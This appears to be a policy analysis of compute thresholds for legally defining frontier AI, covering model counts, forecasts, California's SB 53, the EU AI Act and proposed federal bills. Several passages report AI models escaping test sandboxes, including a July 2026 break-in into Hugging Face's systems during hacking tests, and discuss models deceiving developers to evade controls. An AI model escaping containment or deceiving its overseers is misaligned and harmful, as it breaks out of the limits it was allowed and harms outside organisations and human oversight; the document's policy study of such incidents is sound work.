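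The number of models overstates how many companies have to comply. The 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that covering too many models burdens the developers of harmless ones and dilutes the category of frontier AI. The burden is modest for a company that already tests one such model and can reuse the procedure for the next. Dilution is the more serious problem, because a regulator with a fixed staff must divide its attention among all the models above the line.

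### How the counting method moves the total

Some changes in Epoch's total come from its methods rather than from new models. When a developer gave no details, Epoch often estimated a model's compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models with known compute. When Epoch tried this on models whose totals it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's line. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both estimated from scores at 1.6 × 10^25, could be below the line if the method made an error of average size.

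Other entries depend on judgement. Inflection, an AI start-up, said its 2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Epoch listed the model at 10^25 anyway, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much. Epoch also listed Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still in training. It left out 22 models that it thought were probably under 10^25 but could not rule out. Including them would raise the total from 33 to 55.

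Epoch's search probably misses some of the models that the line was least meant to catch. Epoch looked closely at developers with a lot of hardware, then checked leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above the line. A poor model that a smaller developer trained with 10^25 operations would not stand out on a leaderboard.

Epoch's list and its forecast also count later versions of a model differently. The list counts OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately, although Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built them on an existing frontier model. The forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), counts DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A chart that joined the list to the forecast would therefore have a break where the counting method changes.

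### Forecasts for both lines

Epoch's forecast, published in May 2025, covers "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive or among the best of their time. It extends past trends in spending, chips and the number of models released each year. The ranges in brackets run from Epoch's conservative scenario to its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's 2025 paper, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecasts how many models will pass 10^25.

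| Threshold | Date | Models above it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | End of 2023 | 4 | Estimates of existing models |
| 10^25 | End of 2024 | 21 | Estimates of existing models |
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33 | Estimates of existing models |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103–306 | Forecast |
| 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 2 | Estimates of existing models |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 30 (10–80) | Forecast |
| 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 (61–528) | Forecast |

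In the median forecast, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP doubles about once a year from 2027 to 2030. The count rises this fast because the line stays fixed while the largest training runs grow, by 4.6-fold a year in Epoch's median scenario. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a line at 10^26 is a fifth of it. Two years later, the largest run would be about 10^28 FLOP and the line would be 1% of it, within reach of many more companies.

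Kumar and Manning found that a line set relative to the largest run keeps the number of models above it roughly stable. Epoch's median scenario is consistent with this. It has 11 models released in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with a running total of 235 above the fixed line. The fixed line would still capture several times as many models as the relative line if only one year's releases were counted.

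Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the following months, which fits the forecasts. The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP may be too high, because Epoch's method and trends are both based on the assumption that better models come from larger training runs.

### Frontier models below 10^26

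Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that some of these models had advanced the frontier, that some had used considerably less than 10^26, and that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Anthropic needs. The company decided that the disclosure was worth the harm to its competitive position.

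The statement has large gaps. McCandlish named no models, gave no totals and did not say how many "most" was. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. This removes the most obvious way in which the number could mislead, but leaves other questions of accounting open:

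- **Teacher models.** If a Claude model learned from the outputs of a larger one, its total could be below 10^26 by California's method and above it by the EU's.
- **Number format.** SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations without saying how precise the numbers must be. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, puts Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Two developers could use the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ fourfold.

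Nesov reads McCandlish's statement as consistent with Claude Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having used more than 10^26 operations, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. Some of the earlier Opus models would then be the ones that used less. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, so if McCandlish meant those models, a careful outside estimate was at least three times too high. Anyone who infers compute from performance will overestimate it for an unusually efficient developer, so Epoch's forecast of 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 now looks doubtful.

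Anthropic still appears to be covered by SB 53. The word "most" in the disclosure suggests that at least one Claude model was above the line, and one is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But the law requires no transparency report for a Claude model below the line, such as one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it is among the best in the world.

Amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed the bill by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to an Assembly analysis. Another amendment removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, leaving only the Department of Technology's yearly review.

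### Did the line miss the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 line alone.

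Other accounts point instead to the law's reporting rules. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only critical safety incidents, those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

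KQED's summary is slightly too narrow. SB 53 also covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no one is injured, provided this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during tests designed to bring it out. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so it is arguable whether the exclusion applied. Even if it did not, breaking out through a software flaw is not obviously deception, and the incident would also have had to show the greater risk.

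OpenAI therefore had no duty to report under the definition of an incident, whatever the models' training compute. The compute line may also have ruled out a duty to report, because the definition refers to frontier models, but OpenAI has not published the compute totals needed to check.

| Training compute of the models | Incident definition as enacted | Definition widened to include break-ins |
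|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | No report required | Report required |
| Below 10^26 | No report required | No report required |

Lowering the compute line would not have changed the middle column. McCandlish's explanation is at best half of the answer, and the problem it identifies would be the wrong one to fix alone.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047 instead of vetoing it. But SB 1047's compute line was no lower than SB 53's, so it could not have covered any model that SB 53's line missed. If SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, it would have done so through its other provisions.

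*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes California's SB 53 as a law meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The state generally depends on companies to report such incidents voluntarily when they cause no injury or catastrophic harm.

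### Why less computing goes further

Capable models have fallen below the line mainly because algorithms have improved. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 3.3 × 10^25 in 2024, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2025 and about 4 × 10^24 in 2026. By then it would be below the EU's threshold as well as California's. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would correspond in 2026 to a level of capability that needed 2.7 × 10^27 operations in 2023, 27 times as many.

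It is reasonable to assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek's V3 beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests 21 months later with 6.4 times less compute, a factor of 2.9 a year. Part of the saving came from V3's design, which leaves most of its parameters idle for each token. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 gave Anthropic another threefold gain. These figures are for general ability, and nobody has shown that the compute needed for dangerous skills falls at the same rate.

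Distillation also lowers the total, because a small model trained on a larger one's outputs learns from answers that have already taken compute to find. Maldonado lists related shortcuts, including quantisation and pruning, which deletes parameters that contribute little. Another is "sparse upcycling", which builds a larger model out of an existing one's parameters instead of training it from scratch. In all of these, the capability comes from an earlier training run, so a law that counts only the new run's compute leaves out the compute that produced it.

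Reinforcement learning does count towards the line in both California and the EU, but it weakens the threshold because it adds a lot of capability for the computing it uses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published figures on Anthropic's pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Epoch's estimates for 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet are 3.6 and 3.4 × 10^25 operations, which are equal within the margin of error. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The testers used different settings for different models, so small gaps mean little,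 but this 12-point gap is larger than the one between 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

None of the training totals include the computing done when a model is used. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, by the last section's arithmetic, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons through 50,000 tokens, it uses about 10^16, a hundred times as many, and will often give a better answer. Answering a billion questions this way would use 10^25 operations, equal to the EU's threshold, but none of them would count toward it.

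Competing demands for chips also help to explain why single runs have grown more slowly than the companies' budgets. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI, which had about 500,000 at the time, also needed chips to answer users and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A company can therefore appear to stand still against a threshold on single runs while its total computing grows many times over.

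### A filter that lets the wrong models through

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had warned of much of this in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number is likely to fail. She pointed to smaller models that outperform larger ones, and to gains from better data and from computing done when a model is used. She also objected that governments had given poor justifications for the numbers they chose. Heim and Koessler, writing the same year, accepted the criticism of fixed numbers but defended compute as an easy-to-apply first filter.

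The 2026 evidence supports Hooker's criticism of a fixed threshold. About three years after an executive order introduced the 10^26 line, a leading developer disclosed frontier models below it. The evidence gives less support to her broader doubt about whether compute predicts capability. McCandlish still calls computing an important foundation of AI research, and if Nesov is right that Anthropic's strongest models are above 10^26, compute still roughly ranks a single developer's models. It is a poor way to compare models from different developers, as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's V3 show, and an even worse way to compare models from different years.

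Heim and Koessler's defence depends on the filter rarely missing dangerous models. A first filter can let in harmless models because later tests will clear them, but nobody tests the dangerous ones it leaves out. In the terms used for patent searches, it needs high recall but can have low precision. The line at 10^26 now does the reverse, covering few models and leaving out some of the most capable.

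The defence of the compute line as a first filter is weaker still under SB 53, because the law imposes duties on developers of models above the line without testing what those models can do. The line can still identify leading developers, provided that each trains at least one model above 10^26 operations. Anthropic probably meets that condition, but a developer that reached the frontier using only models trained with less compute would not.

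The EU's line is closer to what Heim and Koessler had in mind, since the Commission can make exceptions in both directions. Because it is lower, it should also miss fewer of the models it was meant to catch, though DeepSeek's V3 would still fall below it by a factor of three. A line low enough to include V3 would take in many more models. In mid-2025, Epoch counted 33 models above 10^25 operations and at least 324 that were probably above 10^23. The count for a line at 3 × 10^24 would fall somewhere in between.

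## How could a legal definition of frontier AI keep up?

A law can keep up with frontier AI if its test relies on something that changes more slowly than training methods, or if an official can update the test. California has not changed its compute threshold since the legislature passed it in 2025. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its 10^25 compute threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

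### A lower threshold, or one that moves

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law with a training threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The proposal, *Advanced AI Framework*, would cover any developer that trains models above that threshold and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic had discussed a revenue cut-off of about $100 million in an earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*.

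This threshold would cover frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations, as many of Anthropic's were in 2026. It would still cover few companies, since only 12 developers had passed 10^25 by mid-2025. The company test also improves on California's, which counts all of a group's revenue. An industrial group with $2 billion in sales and a small AI division would probably not be covered, while a well-funded laboratory with few customers would be covered because of its spending.

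The main objection is that a lower compute threshold would also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold lasts just over two years. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower estimate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, which would make the cut last nearly four and a half years. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense.

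*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The proposed threshold is poor evidence for that charge, because it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules and spare smaller rivals.

A legislature would not need to keep raising or lowering a relative threshold, set at a share of the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, such a threshold keeps the number of covered models roughly stable. But developers keep their training compute totals secret, and outside estimates can be far off. The high end of Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 was four times the low end, and if that model were the largest, the threshold would be just as uncertain.

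A relative threshold can also remove a model from regulation even if the model is no safer. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, and the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations. The law covers a model trained with 8 × 10^25. When a rival completes a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the first model is no longer covered, though its capabilities have not changed. An official could reduce these disruptions by publishing one threshold each January and keeping models covered once they qualify.

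LawAI describes a related idea, which is to cover models that regulators do not yet understand. The US law on toxic chemicals works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the country, and any chemical not on the list counts as new and needs a licence. Similarly, AI models would leave the "frontier" category as regulators learned about them. But a familiar model can still be dangerous, such as one widely known to be good at breaking into computer networks.

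### Testing what models can do

A capability test classifies models by what they can do instead of by their training compute. The 2023 executive order included one alongside its better-known threshold of 10^26 operations. It described models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Improvements in training efficiency would not make that description obsolete.

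LawAI has practical objections to a legal definition based on capability alone. It is notoriously hard to build tests that accurately measure a general-purpose model's capabilities, and such a definition would leave a developer's duties during training largely undefined, because there is not yet a finished model to test.

The version of SB 1047 that California's senate passed combined the two approaches by also covering models expected to perform as well as those trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The assembly deleted that clause. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer would have needed about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to reach the same level in 2026, so the clause would have brought the law close to Anthropic's proposed figure without an amendment. However, developers and the state would have had to agree on which tests to use.

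In August 2026, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law, SB 53, to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor for serious incidents, which OpenAI limited to behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its private data.

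SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and the model escapes during training, after 6 × 10^25. The company already counts as a frontier developer because it intends to pass the threshold, but the model arguably isn't a frontier model yet, so the duty to report incidents involving frontier models might not apply. OpenAI's amendment would close that gap, but it would not cover a model whose planned total is below the threshold.

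Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Others saw the request as convenient publicity for how well OpenAI's unreleased models can hack. The legislature was in the last days of its session and evidently did not settle the matter, since the governor ordered officials in September to study the definition of a reportable incident.

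### Rules for companies and for named models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should target companies because the list of leading developers changes more slowly than the models do. A Michigan bill comes close to a pure version of this approach. According to the Reason Foundation, the bill has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

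The federal FRONTIER Act uses company size only to sort developers that have already crossed 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill's tiers as matching requirements to a developer's size. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that the Commerce Department would set standards for private assessors and step in itself only when a catastrophe seemed imminent. But a company that spent $20 billion on models of 9 × 10^25 operations each would have no duties under the bill, because spending counts only after a developer has crossed the compute threshold. Michigan's approach avoids this gap, but it can miss a firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by learning from a larger model's outputs.

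Officials can also name the models or developers that a law covers. The European Commission, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. It weighs seven criteria, including the model's parameter count, training data, test results and number of users. Designation is the quickest way to cover an efficient model such as DeepSeek's V3, and it gives developers less reason to stay just under a threshold.

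Developers dislike the uncertainty, and American experience gives them some reason to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme. In late July, as the White House neared a final voluntary framework for reviewing models, it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model (Hess 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). With this discretion the government could act quickly, but developers could not have looked up the rule beforehand.

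### Every developer, or only a few

California may largely stop asking who is at the frontier. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, directed officials to study four changes, none of which concerned the compute threshold: placing independent auditors inside large developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify safety documents, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the definition of a critical safety incident.

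In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that went further. The state should set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

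Universal duties would cover a dangerous model regardless of how much compute was used to train it, and developers could not avoid them by training just below a threshold. But they could burden thousands of small firms, and SB 53 was written to spare companies behind the frontier. They would also still require a definition of AI. SB 53 counts any machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs as an AI model, so if the duties used that wording, a firm that sells a credit scorecard based on regression could dispute whether they applied to it. A workable version would keep the universal duties very light, such as reporting when a system breaks into someone else's computers, and require audits only of the largest developers.

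Other groups would keep the scope narrow and the duties modest. The Reason Foundation's best argument is that disclosure by a few companies produces the information lawmakers need before they write stricter rules. American Enterprise Institute research also supports starting with disclosure. There is a political argument for modest duties as well, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

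Under a narrow law, the state collects evidence only from the developers the law covers. If the most efficient developers train below the threshold, the state learns least about the models that made the threshold obsolete. The Reason Foundation concedes a similar point, warning that a static threshold will miss powerful models while still flagging old, inefficient ones.

### How the options score on California's criteria

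When the California Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider stakeholder input, similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and three practical criteria. The criteria are whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The table scores each option on these three criteria. The last column covers another aim from the same section of the law, that definitions should reflect technological developments.

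| Option | Known in advance? | Simple? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Follows the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, as now | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| 10^25 operations plus a company test | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | For a few years |
| A share of the largest run | Only if an official publishes the figure first | Mostly | Poorly, because totals are secret | Partly |
| Capability tests | No | No | Only with access to the model | Yes |
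| Company revenue or AI spending | Yes | Revenue yes, AI spending less so | Revenue yes, AI spending less so | Partly |
| Official designation | No | Yes, once officials publish a list | Yes, once officials publish a list | Yes, if officials act |
| Duties for all developers | Yes | Yes, unless a firm disputes that it makes AI | Mostly | Yes |

The fourth aim should come first, because simplicity and verifiability are useful only if the definition still picks out the right developers. The present definition does worst on that aim, but the other three criteria favour it, so a department that only added up the scores would probably recommend changing nothing.

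A compute threshold near 10^25 operations, combined with a company test and a power of designation, seems to be the strongest option available. Most developers would know before training whether the definition covers them, and officials would need to use their discretion only for the exceptions.

The department's conclusions are not yet known. In August 2026, California's register of agency reports listed the first one as due on 1 January 2027 and showed none filed. The department considered only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, so it did not invite comments on the Hugging Face break-in of July or on Anthropic's disclosure in December. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

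### Who may change the threshold

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | The Parliament or the Council can block it |
| California SB 53 | The legislature | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, once a year |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | It could not change the $100 million cost test |
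| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Commerce Department | It had to update its technical conditions regularly |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Increases only |

The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It can do this through a delegated act, a measure adopted under powers granted in an existing EU law. This doesn't require a new law, so the EU's delay is a choice. South Korea's threshold is in an enforcement decree, which the government can also amend without a new act.

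California gave up most of its flexibility while drafting SB 53. An earlier draft let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered so that it would keep pace with the technology, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators replaced that power with the department's yearly report to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). If the governor had signed SB 1047 in 2024, a state agency could have been setting the compute threshold from January 2027.

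The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the main reason to lower the thresholds, but the Under Secretary could only raise them. The bill would require a review at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Export officials raised their computer limits for years because fast machines had become common, but that reason doesn't justify exempting a dangerous model.

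The July text would also stop states from adding duties in the same areas, so a state could not make up for a federal threshold that had become too high. In November, Representative Trahan outlined a revised version that Hashim and colleagues describe as a federal floor, which would normally let states require more.

The new office may struggle to use even its limited power. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts, while this bill creates the Under Secretary in a definition and provides little else. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law has a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal covers the override of state laws in far more detail than the threshold definitions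 or the methods of measurement.

### What US law lets a federal agency redefine

When Congress writes a number into a statute, an agency generally cannot change it. Congress can instead authorise the agency to set the number, but the agency must then normally publish a proposal, take and answer public comments, and issue a final rule. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives estimates of six months to more than four years for this process, with averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration.

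Those delays are long by AI standards. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold that an agency proposes at 10^25 would have to fall to about 2 × 10^24 after 18 months to catch the same capability, and to about 2 × 10^23 after three and a half years.

Agencies can issue rules faster for "good cause". One agency relied on this exception for decades to issue weekly rules on the volume of farm produce, because it could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. The export control bureau skipped the usual 30-day wait for its October 2023 chip rule. Congress can also set deadlines or let an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, which would suit a threshold that needs a yearly update.

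Courts also limit how far an agency can update a definition. Until 2024, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute under the Chevron doctrine. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), they decide for themselves which reading is best. LawAI illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today a court would choose between the two readings itself. If an agency tried to redefine "frontier model" without clear authority, a court hearing a challenge would judge its reading the same way.

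An agency may need authority to change what a definition measures as well as the threshold. If it could change only the threshold for training compute, it could not switch to counting the operations a model uses to answer questions, even if those came to matter more. Export officials had a similar problem when their measure of computer speed failed, because setting a new limit could not fix the measure.

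Courts could reject a very broad grant of power to an agency. Congress must give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, but some justices may want a stricter one. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance, and the scope of AI regulation could qualify. The FRONTIER Act's instructions on setting thresholds would probably satisfy both requirements.

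A relative threshold may also be hard to keep current through agency rules. According to Van Arsdale and Frazier, an agency that refers to an outside standard in its rules must name a specific version, so the rule does not change when the standard does. Congress can refer to future versions, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to a national list of medicines. A threshold that followed a published index of the largest training runs would therefore be safest in the statute itself.

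### Borrowing the habits of statisticians

Statistical agencies have dealt with moving definitions for much longer than AI regulators, and several of their practices would transfer.

A regulator should give every definition a date and a version number, and each published list of covered developers should name the version it used. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this, because a changed threshold would apply only to obligations that arise after the change takes effect.

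After changing its definition, the regulator should publish the count under both the old and new versions for a year or two, as the Census Bureau could have done when it reworded its survey. If California had cut its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 in mid-2025, the number of covered models in Epoch's data would have risen from 2 to 33 without anyone training a new one. A reader who saw only the new total might have thought that developers had suddenly released many more models.

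Collecting the underlying numbers helps even more. The US Patent Office published each patent's score beside its label, so researchers can apply their own cut-off. A regulator could do the same by asking developers for their compute at each stage. Suppose a model used 9 × 10^24 operations in pre-training, 2.7 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning and 1.6 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data. Its total is 1.33 × 10^25 if the law counts synthetic data, as the EU does, and 1.17 × 10^25 if it does not. With all three figures, an official can work out whether the model is covered under any rule based on them, including future ones.

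Governments should also publish who is covered. In New York City, researchers could not tell whether employers were ignoring the hiring law or were not covered by it. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes a public registry of the large developers that file under the FRONTIER Act. The registry would be more useful if it also listed developers that claim to fall below the threshold. Developers treat their exact totals as trade secrets, and Anthropic saw even its vague December statement as a competitive disadvantage, but a registry could limit disclosure by showing only which side of the threshold each model is on.

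Counting frontier models and regulating them need separate definitions. An annual count of models trained with more than fixed amounts of compute, such as 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, would stay comparable for decades, while the legal threshold could change as often as necessary. Federal agencies already do something similar, listing all their AI uses under one broad definition and applying safeguards to a narrower group.

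### Where laws differ from surveys

The comparison has limits, because a firm gains nothing by falling outside a survey, whereas a developer that falls outside a safety law avoids audits and penalties. Firms therefore adjust to legal thresholds, as Nvidia did when it designed the A800 chip to fall just below an export limit. Publishing a new threshold a year early is good practice in statistics, but in law it would give developers a year to plan a training run just below it, such as 9.9 × 10^24 operations under a threshold of 10^25. That is a reason to pair any published threshold with a power to designate models that fall below it.

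Firms also have a stake in how lawmakers write the definition. Opponents of SB 53 won a higher revenue test and the removal of the Attorney General's power in the same round of amendments. Statistical offices face some pressure because companies like to appear to use AI, but this mostly affects the companies' survey answers and seldom the wording of the questions.

A statistical office can publish adoption rates under both an old and a new definition without harm, but a legislature that enforced both would leave firms unsure which one bound them. The old legal definition could therefore be kept only for counting.

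Classification errors also matter more when a law covers few companies. The errors of the Patent Office's first classifier nearly cancelled out, so its total was about right. A frontier law covers perhaps a dozen developers. If it includes one harmless company and misses one dangerous one, the total is still correct, but the law doesn't cover the company it most needed to regulate.
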